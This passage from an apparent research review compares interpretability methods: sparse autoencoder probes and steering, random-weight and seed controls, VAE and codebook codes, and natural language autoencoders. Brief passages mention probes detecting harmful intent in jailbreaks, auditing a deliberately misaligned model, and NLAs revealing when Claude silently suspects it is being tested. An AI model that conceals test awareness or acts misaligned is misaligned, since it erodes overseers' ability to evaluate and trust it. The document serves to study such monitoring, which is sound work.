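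The ordinary probe's success is also evidence about how far the theory of linear readability applies. Linear probes failed on the artificial data when a known concept appeared in new combinations, but here the probe could still detect harmful intent almost perfectly with new jailbreaks. Interference from other concepts may be mild for some properties researchers want to detect, even if a linear map could not read every concept in the layer.

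These two negative studies share two authors, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, and both rely mainly on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and the Gemma Scope SAEs. The studies' agreement is therefore less informative than agreement between unrelated teams using different models would be.

### Why the studies disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from the baselines. In an earlier write-up by Kantamneni and Engels, SAE probes beat the baselines 27 per cent of the time when data were scarce. In *Takeaways from Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the team says that promising results like this repeatedly disappeared when they looked for stronger baselines.

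The way a probe combines tokens can change how SAE probes compare with baselines. A probe on the last token alone can miss information from earlier in the text. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore used max pooling, which gives the SAE probe each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text. Its win rate against last-token baselines rose from 2.2 to 19.6 per cent, but fell to 8.7 per cent when they added a baseline that learns which tokens to attend to in the raw activations. A more positive 2024 study by Bricken and colleagues had used max pooling for both SAE latents and raw activations. Max-pooled raw activations are a weak baseline, because a single coordinate of a raw activation may have no meaning of its own. Lamsiyah and colleagues add that pooling can't explain every disagreement between studies, because the models, data and selected latents also differ.

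The 2026 reply, Jørgensen and Hansen's *Steering LLMs? Actually, Sparse Autoencoders can outperform simple baselines*, concerns steering and doesn't dispute the probing results. It responds to *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark on which SAEs did worse than simpler methods both at steering a model towards a topic and at detecting concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen matched latents with the tags people had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They kept the 50 best matches for each site and chose a separate steering strength for each latent. AxBench had used automatically written labels and one strength for all latents.

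With these changes, SAEs steered the chat version of Gemma-2-9B almost as well as LoRA, a method that trains a small set of extra weights. Human labels and the choice of latents therefore made a large difference. Prompting still worked better, though, and the approach did not work well on Llama-3.1-8B. The score also covers only topics for which the SAE had a well-matched latent, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues fixed their tasks in advance. An SAE with some latents that steer well can still lack one for harmful intent.

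Researchers also disagree about what a probing test can show. In a reply to the DeepMind post, Sam Marks argues that even a perfect SAE might not produce probes that generalise better, because a classifier that uses fewer concepts is not necessarily more robust. Nanda responds that a complete and clear set of concepts should have worked better, and that the size of the gap suggests the SAEs missed the right ones. But harmful intent may not be a single concept in the model, and people who label requests may define it differently.

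Marks thinks a fairer test would let people keep or remove latents according to their meaning. Kantamneni and colleagues tried an automated version, using a language model to rank eight latents by relevance and then discarding the lowest-ranked ones. Keeping only the most relevant latent raised the AUC on changed data by 0.024 for "living room" and by 0.052 for a question-answering task. These gains were much smaller than the drop caused by the change in data, so irrelevant latents were not the main reason the SAE probes failed.

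## Random controls for sparse autoencoder features

Choosing latents by their meaning requires reliable descriptions of them. A large SAE has too many latents for people to describe, so language models usually write and score the descriptions. High scores may come from what the studied model has learned, from regularities in the text, or from the SAE itself. To distinguish these sources, researchers have given the studied model random weights, fixed part of the SAE at random values, and retrained the SAE from a different random initialisation.

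### How a language model scores a latent

In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) run 10 million tokens of text through the studied model and record where each latent fires. They show another language model 40 short passages that activate the latent, with the active tokens marked, and ask for a short description. A scoring model then uses the description to make predictions about other passages.

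In simulation scoring, the scoring model predicts how strongly the latent activates on each token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and actual strengths. In detection, the model predicts whether any token in a passage activates the latent. In fuzzing, the model is given passages with some tokens marked and predicts whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the latent.

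Suppose a latent fires on "the" only in legal documents, but its description is just "the word 'the'". Fuzzing could give a high score, because the description picks out the right tokens. Detection would give a lower one, because nearly every passage contains "the". Paulo and colleagues therefore recommend using both.

The score of a single latent also depends on the details of the procedure. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) varied the text collection, the sample of passages, the describing model and the wording of the description. Together these choices caused more variation than the type of SAE did. When only the wording changed, stable differences between latents made up 82 to 93 per cent of the variance in detection scores, but only 24 to 27 per cent of the variance in fuzzing scores. Averages over many latents were more stable.

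### Transformers with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, mainly used fuzzing. They trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and scored 100 latents from each SAE. They compared five versions of each model:

| Version | What is random |
|---|---|
| Trained | Nothing |
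| Initial | All weights, as they were before Pythia's training |
| Re-randomised | All weights, with the mean and variance of each trained matrix |
| Re-randomised, embeddings kept | All weights except the vectors for tokens at the input and output |
| Noise control | The input vector of every token, drawn afresh each time the token occurs |

In the largest model, the average fuzzing scores of the trained and random-weight versions overlapped, while the noise control scored close to chance. In the smallest model, the random-weight versions scored relatively poorly, so fuzzing scores sometimes differ between trained and random-weight models.

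A random network can produce describable latents because it still represents different words with different vectors. If the input is a sparse sum of directions, x = Dz, then multiplying it by a random matrix W gives (WD)z, which is the same sparse code z with new directions. The word "dog" also enters a random transformer as the same vector every time, so an SAE can learn a latent for it, and the description "the word 'dog'" will score well. In the noise control, "dog" has no consistent vector for a latent to detect. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random networks can make their inputs look sparser than they were, and they leave open which effect explains the scores.

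Latents from trained and random models differed in how widely their activity was spread over different tokens. Heap and colleagues measured this spread with entropy, which is 0 for a latent that fires on one token and about 2.1 nats for one that fires equally on eight. Entropy rose through the layers of trained models, but latents from random models mostly continued to fire on only one or a few tokens. The noise control also had high entropy, so a latent with high entropy does not necessarily represent something abstract.

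Bricken and colleagues had seen something similar in 2023, when they trained an SAE on a one-layer transformer with random weights. The SAE had many latents for single tokens, such as "span" and "file", but they couldn't find sensible descriptions for the rest. A commenter in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* argues that single-token latents account for much of the later result, since they are the easiest to describe. Heap and colleagues don't claim that SAEs find nothing extra in trained models. Their results show that a high average score doesn't establish that an SAE has found something the model learned.

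### Recovering known directions

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) began with artificial data, where they could compare the learned directions with the true ones. They made 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 random directions, with about 20 active at a time. They gave each SAE 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones to match the data.

When all the true directions were equally common, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9 per cent of them. The BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none, yet they explained about 67 per cent of the variance. For BatchTopK, only three true directions had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any latent.

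Korznikov and colleagues then made some directions much more common than others, just as some concepts are much more common than others in text. All four SAEs explained about 71 per cent of the variance. The TopK SAE recovered 43 per cent of the directions and the other three recovered 7 to 9 per cent, almost all of them among the most common.

This test is demanding because the formula and simulations in the previous section suggest a width of about 200 dimensions, twice that of these activations. But TopK found the directions when they were equally common, so the data contained enough information to find them. The other SAEs reconstructed the activations fairly well, but this did not show that they had found the directions.

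### Freezing part of the autoencoder

Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with restricted ones on real language models, whose true directions are unknown. A frozen decoder keeps its random directions throughout training, while the encoder learns when to use each. A soft-frozen decoder can adjust its directions, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. A frozen encoder keeps its random weights, so training can change only the activation threshold and the decoder.

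One test was causal editing. To make the model place Paris in Japan, the researchers encoded "Paris" and "Tokyo" and learned which latents to copy from "Tokyo" to "Paris". The edit should leave other facts alone, such as the language spoken in Paris. The score averages success at changing the country and success at preserving the other facts.

The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents, 160 of them active on average, at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Probing accuracy is the accuracy of a classifier that uses a single latent.

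| SAE | Variance explained | Probing accuracy | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Korznikov and colleagues also used a form of detection to score descriptions of 200 latents per SAE. The average accuracy was 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the one with the soft-frozen decoder.

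According to the paper's abstract, the restricted SAEs match fully trained ones, but that comparison uses the best restricted SAE for each measure. No single restricted SAE matches the trained SAE throughout the table. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama-3-8B, the trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. Each comparison used only three training runs per SAE, so a non-significant difference is weak evidence that the two were equally good.

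Some of the editing scores are weak evidence about either kind of SAE. An edit that did nothing would score about 0.5, because it would fail to make the change but preserve everything else. In Llama, one frozen SAE explained none of the variance and performed at chance in probing, yet it scored 0.485 for editing, compared with 0.527 for the trained SAE.

### Why a random dictionary can score well

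Gemma-2-2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions, so the dictionary has 32 random directions for every dimension. The encoder can learn which 160 directions happen to suit a given activation. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that this explains the reconstructions but have not confirmed it.

Descriptions and single-latent probes depend on when a latent fires, which the encoder determines. With a frozen decoder, a latent can still learn to fire on words for kindness even though its decoder direction is arbitrary. Freezing the encoder is therefore the harsher test for these measures, and the frozen-encoder version did worse on both. Only about 30 per cent of its latents had a description score above 0.7. Its probing score was still well above chance (0.5), perhaps because a few of the 73,728 latents will correlate with almost any concept by luck.

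The soft-frozen decoder is not fully random, because training can still turn its directions towards features. A unit vector with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point has a perpendicular component of length 0.6, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Training can point this component in any direction perpendicular to the start. A random direction typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.02 with any given feature, but training could raise this to roughly 0.6.

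Tightening the limit from 0.8 to 0.95 shrinks the free component to 0.31. Variance explained then fell from 0.785 to 0.691, but the probing score fell only from 0.659 to 0.637 and the editing score from 0.728 to 0.681, so these downstream scores depend only partly on the free component.

### Changing only the random seed

An ordinary SAE also starts from random values, and its final dictionary depends on them. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the seed. They matched latents between the two SAEs to maximise average similarity. A latent counted as shared if matching by encoder direction and by decoder direction gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases.

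Two TopK SAEs trained on Pythia-160M from different random seeds, each with about 33,000 latents, shared 42 per cent of their latents. For SAEs with about 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 per cent. Paulo and Belrose also compared nine seeds for Pythia and found that about 35 per cent of the latents in a typical SAE appeared in none of the others.

Many unshared latents were hard to describe, but some were not. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description had a detection score of 0.865. The cosine similarity between this latent and its assigned partner in the other SAE was only about 0.1. A single training run can therefore miss features that people would find meaningful.

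Longer training increases the overlap between runs. In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026), the share of latents with a very close match in another run rose to 20 per cent after 200 million activations, so a low match rate may partly reflect short training. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on up to 10 billion tokens, but about 8 per cent of the latents still hardly ever recurred.

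For their main experiment, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2. They called a latent stable if at least 95 per cent of the other SAEs had a similar decoder direction, and unstable if at most 5 per cent did.

| SAE | Average active latents | Variance explained | Unstable latents (%) | Stable latents (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3 | 81.0 |
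| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4 | 62.0 |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8 | 52.2 |

Removing the stable latents damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable latents fired less often. Their descriptions were more often about spelling, such as "Tor" at the start of a word, while those of stable latents more often mentioned phrases or grammatical constructions.

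Gerasimov and colleagues also repeated the random-model control. SAEs trained on a random GPT-2 could still get high detection scores, but few of their latents were stable across seeds. Recurrence therefore distinguished the trained model from the random one, while the latents' descriptions did not. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that recurrence still doesn't show that a latent has the right meaning. Every seed could, for example, learn the same "starts with S" latent that fails on "short".

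### Different directions in the same space

Two SAEs can represent the same part of activation space without sharing a latent. Suppose one has three directions in a plane, at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and the other has directions at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. The closest pairs have a cosine similarity of 0.5, so none counts as a match, but both SAEs can reconstruct every point in the plane with non-negative weights. The first SAE reconstructs the point (1, 0) with one latent, and the second does so by adding two, (0.5, 0.87) + (0.5, −0.87).

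Gerasimov and colleagues tested this idea on artificial data with 80 ordinary directions and 20 more that all lay in one plane. The ordinary directions recurred in nearly every SAE, but those in the plane had only about a 25 per cent chance of recurring. In GPT-2, the main directions among one SAE's unstable latents also spanned roughly the same space as another SAE's unstable latents.

In GPT-2, however, the space is much larger than a plane. By one measure it has about 60 per cent as many dimensions as the activations, and even two random subspaces of that size would overlap a lot. Gerasimov and colleagues accept that their results don't prove that every unstable latent arises this way. If many do, an unstable latent may still describe something real, but its particular direction is one choice among several.

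### What successful edits can show

Edits to Bricken and colleagues' Arabic latent and to the weekday plane studied by Engels and colleagues changed model outputs as expected, which is better evidence than a good description. But the soft-frozen SAE's editing score shows that a successful edit doesn't require a fully learned dictionary. An edit can also work through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use.

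Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a counterexample of this kind from Makelov and colleagues. Suppose the first coordinate of an activation encodes a concept but has no effect on the output, while the second affects the output but is normally zero. Two inputs that differ in the concept have activations (−1, 0) and (1, 0). Replacing the first activation's component along the diagonal (1, 1)/√2 with the second's changes (−1, 0) to (0, 1). The output changes because the second coordinate is no longer zero, even though the concept did not affect the output through that coordinate before the replacement.

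Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, warns of a related problem: a latent's decoder direction can match a known feature even though the latent never fires for it. The evidence is limited. The abstract reports this problem for up to 77 per cent of well-matched features in a poor SAE, but only one of the 17 cases behind that figure met the paper's standard for a good match. In a later run, three of 18 good matches had this problem.

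### Controls for VAEs and codebooks

Some studies of VAEs and codebooks include partial equivalents of these controls. Garg and colleagues removed random directions to test CLVQ-VAE. This tests whether a code's direction matters to a probe, but not whether the code would also appear in an untrained language model. Locatello and colleagues compared VAEs trained with different seeds, but on images rather than language-model representations.

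A direct equivalent of Heap and colleagues' control would fit the same codebook to a trained and a random transformer. The random transformer would probably still yield codes for individual words, because each word enters it as a consistent vector. A random encoder might therefore score well on Zhang's count of codebook entries per word in T5VQVAE.

The sentence VAEs need a different control, since their decoders learn to generate text from the code. One could freeze a random encoder, train only the decoder, and repeat the tests for semantic roles. If classifiers still identified the doer of an action as accurately as they do with a trained encoder, the sentences' words and templates would be enough to explain the result.

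## How the interpretability claims for the three families compare

Researchers have run random controls mainly on SAEs, and few studies apply the same test to all three families. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless compare the families in their survey, *Bridging Compositional and Distributional Semantics*, starting from four properties that a representation of meaning should have.

### Four properties and three verdicts

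Zhang and colleagues call the first property faithfulness. A code is faithful if it keeps the sentence's meaning, so that a simple map can read out each part of that meaning and the decoder can restore it. "Faithful encoding" is a clearer name, because a code can have this property without resembling anything a language model computes.

The second property gives each attribute its own subspace of the code, plus one subspace for everything else. Changing the doer should then move the code only within the doer's subspace. Faithful encoding doesn't guarantee this. Suppose four sentences about a bird have these codes:

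| Doer | "chased the bird" | "saw the bird" |
|---|---|---|
| the dog | (1, 1) | (1, −1) |
| the fox | (−1, 0.7) | (−1, −0.7) |

The signs of the coordinates correctly identify the doer and the action every time. But replacing the dog with the fox lowers the second coordinate in one sentence and raises it in the other, so the coordinate for the action also depends on the doer.

The last two items on the list, composition and localised control, correspond to the reusable shifts and local edits in the opening section. Separate subspaces don't guarantee composition either. If replacing the dog moved only the first coordinate, but by 2 in one sentence and by 1 in the other, no single vector would make the change in both.

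Zhang and colleagues describe VAE spaces as smooth and suited to interpolation and gradual search. They find VQ-VAEs easier to interpret because the codes form clusters, but say this restricts composition. They credit SAEs with strong interpretability and localised control, but add that a linear structure may not capture complex meanings.

The survey contains no experiment comparing the three families. It bases its conclusions on the shape of each latent space and on separate studies, which share few datasets or metrics. Studies of sentiment VAEs typically edit Yelp reviews and check the results with a classifier, HRQ-VAE paraphrases questions, and LinguaLens uses sentence pairs based on linguistics textbooks.

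The existing direct comparisons only partly support the verdicts. T5VQVAE scored about three times as high on interpolation as Optimus, a VAE, but the two models differ in much more than the codebook. Codebooks restrict composition when each input gets a single code, but less when it gets a sequence of codes, as in T5VQVAE. The limit on SAEs follows from their linear decoder, though it may matter little for the circle of weekdays if Llama treats the days as separate states.

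The survey seems to overstate how well SAEs allow localised control. In LinguaLens, removing the chosen latents rarely did much better than removing random ones. The survey's main table also lists contrastive activation addition as an SAE method, but this technique steers a model with a difference between average activations and needs no SAE.

Zhang and colleagues add that any of the three families could have all four properties if suitable terms were added to its training objective. This makes the families harder to compare, because the labels used in training may matter more than the type of bottleneck. The sentence model that separated roles best was trained with labels for each role and its content, while SAEs are normally trained without labels.

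### Four claims about one latent

Lamsiyah and colleagues start from the evidence instead. Their review of 138 SAE studies separates four claims, which a latent labelled "dog as doer" can illustrate:

- **Recovery.** The SAE has found a direction that was really there, which researchers can check directly only on artificial data.
- **Description.** The label predicts where the latent fires, including on hard cases such as "the cat chased the dog", where it should stay off.
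- **Faithfulness.** The language model itself uses the direction, for example to work out what the dog might do next.
- **Usefulness.** The latent helps with some task, such as making the model write about dogs doing things.

A latent can pass one of these tests and fail another. In the GPT-2 experiment in *From Correlation to Cause*, latents that responded more selectively to one name tended to have less causal effect on the answer (correlation −0.56). With fifteen of the selective latents removed at once, the model still answered 98 per cent of prompts correctly. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that a weak effect like this doesn't prove that a latent is unused, because another part of the network may carry the same information.

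Strong effects need care too, because an SAE's edited copy of an activation also contains reconstruction errors, as in the VQLC study. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an edit that avoids adding them:

h′ = h + D(z′ − z)

Here h is the activation, D is the dictionary, and z and z′ are the codes before and after the edit. An edit that leaves the code unchanged also leaves the activation unchanged.

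Few studies trace a mechanism. Lamsiyah and colleagues classed 15 studies as being about linguistic distinctions such as grammar or script. Of these, they recorded 14 as describing features, 13 as editing features or building something with them, and only one as tracing how a computation depends on features. They warn that the counts cover only the contributions they extracted, so a study may contain experiments that the counts omit.

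The four claims apply to the other families to different degrees. The question of faithfulness applies as much to codebooks fitted to stored activations, such as CLVQ-VAE and VQLC, as it does to SAEs, but it does not apply to sentence VAEs or T5VQVAE because they generate the text themselves.

Lamsiyah and colleagues also grade the evidence for each claim. For claims about control, a few selected successes, such as Zhang's examples of T5VQVAE arithmetic, count as weak evidence. Moderate evidence requires an improvement over a baseline and a check on other abilities. The sentence VAE's 71 successful verb edits out of 100 are better evidence than selected examples, but they meet neither requirement.

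### What each measure can establish

| Family | Typical measure | What a good score can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | Smoothness of a path between two sentences | The decoded sentences take a direct route | Whether the change is gradual |
| VAE | Accuracy of a classifier for roles | The code contains the role, or something that goes with it | Whether the classifier recognised a topic or template |
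| VAE | Disentanglement measures | Known factors occupy separate coordinates | Anything about factors without labels |
| VQ-VAE | Number or perplexity of entries in use | The codebook has not collapsed | Whether the entries mean anything |
| VQ-VAE | Fall in accuracy or confidence after removing a code's direction | A probe or the model's output depends on that direction | Whether the concept did the damage, or something all the codes share |
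| VQ-VAE | Change in output after swapping codes | Later computation uses the code | Whether a model without the codebook works the same way |
| SAE | Variance explained with few active latents | The dictionary can rebuild the activations | Whether its directions are the model's own |
| SAE | Description score | A label predicts where the latent fires | Whether the model learned or uses the concept |
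| SAE | Effect of clamping or removing a latent | The direction can change the output | Whether the model normally relies on it |

Measures with the same purpose can give conflicting scores. The mutual information gap, a common measure of disentanglement, is the difference between the amounts of information that the two most informative coordinates carry about a factor. Modularity measures whether each coordinate carries information about only one factor. If two coordinates encode the doer of an action equally well and nothing else, their modularity is perfect but the gap is zero.

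Scores from different families are even harder to compare. Optimus scored 0.22 for the smoothness of its paths, CLVQ-VAE reduced a probe's accuracy on film reviews by 93.2 per cent, and descriptions of an SAE's latents in Gemma were 90 per cent accurate. Putting all three on a scale from 0 to 1 would not make them comparable, because a good result means something different for each. An abrupt path can get a perfect smoothness score, and the fall of 93.2 per cent left the probe far less accurate than guessing. Descriptions can also score well for a random transformer.

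The three scores are also computed from different things: the sentences a decoder generates, a probe's outputs and another language model's predictions. Ranking the families would require one test that applies to all three. Localised control could be that test, because researchers can measure how often an edit succeeds and how much everything else changes for any code. They would have to fit all three autoencoders to the same activations, edit each code and run the original model on the results. Lu and colleagues fitted VAEs and SAEs to the same activations when they tested VAEase, but they measured only reconstruction and sparsity.

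### Steering a model into another language

Steering is the most common test of usefulness for SAEs. *CLaS-Bench* (Gurgurov, Al Ghussin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a method can make a model answer in a chosen language, using 70 questions in each of 32 languages. The score is the harmonic mean of the share of answers in the right language and the answers' relevance to the question, so a method scores badly if its answers are in the right language but irrelevant.

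The simplest method averages the activations for text in each language and takes the difference, Δ = average(target) − average(source). It then adds Δ, scaled to a chosen strength, to the activation at one layer. The SAE version averages the codes instead, takes the difference and decodes it. The table gives scores for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Method | Average of 32 languages | Chinese | Japanese | Tibetan |
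|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 84.5 | 97.6 | 84.6 | 8.5 |
| Language-specific neurons | 80.1 | 96.2 | 83.5 | 7.6 |
| Instruction in English | 67.7 | 60.4 | 48.0 | 33.5 |
| Instruction in the target language | 67.3 | 76.6 | 72.6 | 38.2 |
| Direction from a linear probe | 48.6 | 92.3 | 35.5 | 5.6 |
| Difference of means in SAE codes | 42.3 | 85.4 | 10.0 | 6.1 |

The simple difference of means, applied at layer 20, scored twice as high as the SAE version, applied at layer 25. Lamsiyah and colleagues caution against attributing the gap to the dictionary, because the layers differed and public SAEs existed for only five of the model's layers. An SAE at some other layer might have done better. But layer 20 was one of those five, and the SAE version still did best at layer 25, so using the same layer for both methods would probably not have closed the gap.

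The algebra narrows down the explanation. Gurgurov and colleagues add the SAE's reconstruction error back after the edit, so both methods simply add a fixed vector to the activation. Decoding the difference between two average codes gives the difference between two average copies. Before scaling, and at the same layer, this means that

SAE direction = difference in average activations − difference in average errors.

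If the SAE made the same average error in both languages, the two directions would be identical. A poor result therefore suggests errors that differ between languages, which fits the suggestion in *CLaS-Bench* that the SAEs' training data covered some languages badly. The strength of the push may also have mattered. The text of the benchmark paper gives 15 as the SAE version's best setting, the highest of the three tested, so a stronger push might have scored higher. (Lamsiyah and colleagues give the setting as 5.)

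This experiment also used every latent that differed between the languages. Gurgurov and colleagues cite earlier work by Chou and colleagues in which changing a single well-chosen latent switched the language up to 90 per cent of the time. Jørgensen and Hansen likewise found that choosing better latents made SAEs much more competitive at steering towards topics.

A feature's usefulness also depends on the goal. Lamsiyah and colleagues contrast CLaS-Bench, whose task needs language information, with LangSAE, a method that removes this information from text embeddings so that a search can match documents across languages. Even within one task, the benefit can depend on the wording of the prompt. In a sentiment study that they reanalysed, strengthening a set of SAE latents in Gemma-2-2B raised the F1 score from 45.3 to 82.5 with one prompt, and from 86.4 to 89.4 with another.

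CLaS-Bench includes no VAE or codebook. The nearest result for codebooks is the topic steering by Tamkin and colleagues.

### A code written in English

Researchers describe an SAE's latents after training, whereas a natural language autoencoder (NLA) uses a text description as its code. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) builds an NLA from two copies of the language model under study. One copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation in place of a word and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The other, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from this text alone.

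Both copies first learn from summaries, written by Claude, of the text that led to each activation. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbaliser for descriptions from which the reconstructor can closely reproduce the original activation, while the reconstructor learns from the same descriptions. A KL penalty keeps the verbaliser near its initial style, since the reconstruction loss doesn't penalise unreadable text. The trained NLAs for three Claude models explained 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in the activations. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French reduced this only slightly, so the NLAs don't seem to rely on a hidden code in the wording.

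The result resembles T5VQVAE's sequence of codebook entries, except that people already know what the entries mean. Anthropic's announcement for general readers, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), presents this as an advantage over SAEs, whose output still needs interpretation.

The evidence that NLAs help with audits comes partly from Anthropic's own checks before releasing models. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer began, which led the researchers to suspect faulty training data. They then found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in its original language. In an automated test, agents had to find out why a deliberately misaligned model behaved as it did. Agents with an NLA did better than the baselines and could succeed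 without seeing the model's training data.

Edited descriptions can also be used to steer the model. When Claude was planning to end a rhyme with "rabbit", Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote the description to be about a mouse. They passed both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activation, which changed the rhyme about half the time.

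*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tested a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, on information that it doesn't readily report: a blogger's age group, the period of a book and an essay writer's native language. For almost every wording of the question, Qwen was more accurate when it read NLA descriptions of a few of its own activations than when it read the text itself. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone, so an NLA has less room to improve a stronger model's accuracy on this test.

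NLA descriptions also contain invented details. One description of a passage about Korean historical records included a source that was not in the passage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were right more often than specific ones, and that claims repeated across neighbouring tokens were more reliable. They recommend reading the descriptions for themes and confirming any finding by another method.

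Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, measured the problem in four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. The source text contradicted or failed to support between 76 and 93 per cent of the NLAs' claims. Even so, a separate language model that read only the descriptions answered questions about topic, tense and similar properties with 79 to 86 per cent accuracy. For a text about a performer whose real name was Di'Jonn Grizzell, one NLA produced "Kristopher Ellis" and "Tracy Ellzell". Both names are wrong, but they convey that the text gives someone's real name.

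Lek and colleagues also use a stricter measure, under which a description must help more than the description of a closely related text with a different answer. They illustrate it with "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book", which pose the same problem as the dog and cat example. Scores on this measure improved early in training, but the tasks used to calculate them cover properties such as sentiment, tense and number, so the result doesn't show that NLAs get semantic roles right.

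The training objective partly explains the invented claims, because it rewards any text that helps the reconstructor, whether or not the text is true. It can also fail to reward true statements. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. A description that narrows this to left or right is informative, but the average of those two directions is zero, the same as the average of all four, so the reconstructor's best guess does not improve. Lek and colleagues' alternative, Flow-NLA, rewards a description for narrowing down the possible activations even when their average stays the same. It kept most of the gains in usefulness while limiting the growth in unsupported claims.

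In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue more generally that a good reconstruction shows that a description contains enough information to pick out an activation, but the description can still be wrong about what the activation does. They apply this to Anthropic's finding that NLAs can reveal when Claude suspects a test without saying so. The NLA descriptions mentioned testing more often in evaluations than in ordinary use, and less often when researchers made the tests more realistic. Šekrst and Geld reply that the same pattern would appear if the activation recorded only that a prompt looks artificial.

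In an SAE, a wrong label leaves the latent and its direction unchanged, so the accuracy of the label is partly separate from the quality of the reconstruction. In an NLA, the wrong words are part of the code, and removing them can make the reconstruction worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting false claims harmed reconstruction less on average than deleting true ones, but the difference was too noisy to identify individual errors.

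Better reconstruction doesn't reliably reduce false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training, while Lek and colleagues, who retrained NLAs on three open models, found that the rate of unsupported claims rose as reconstruction improved. In Bazzani and Mossing's tests, every score rose early in training, but the scores for the period of a book and for revealing steps in a mathematical problem later fell. They then added a short final phase in which a language model rewarded true claims about the text and penalised false ones. This made the descriptions substantially more accurate, but less sensitive to concepts they had injected into the activations. When they applied the same reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague.
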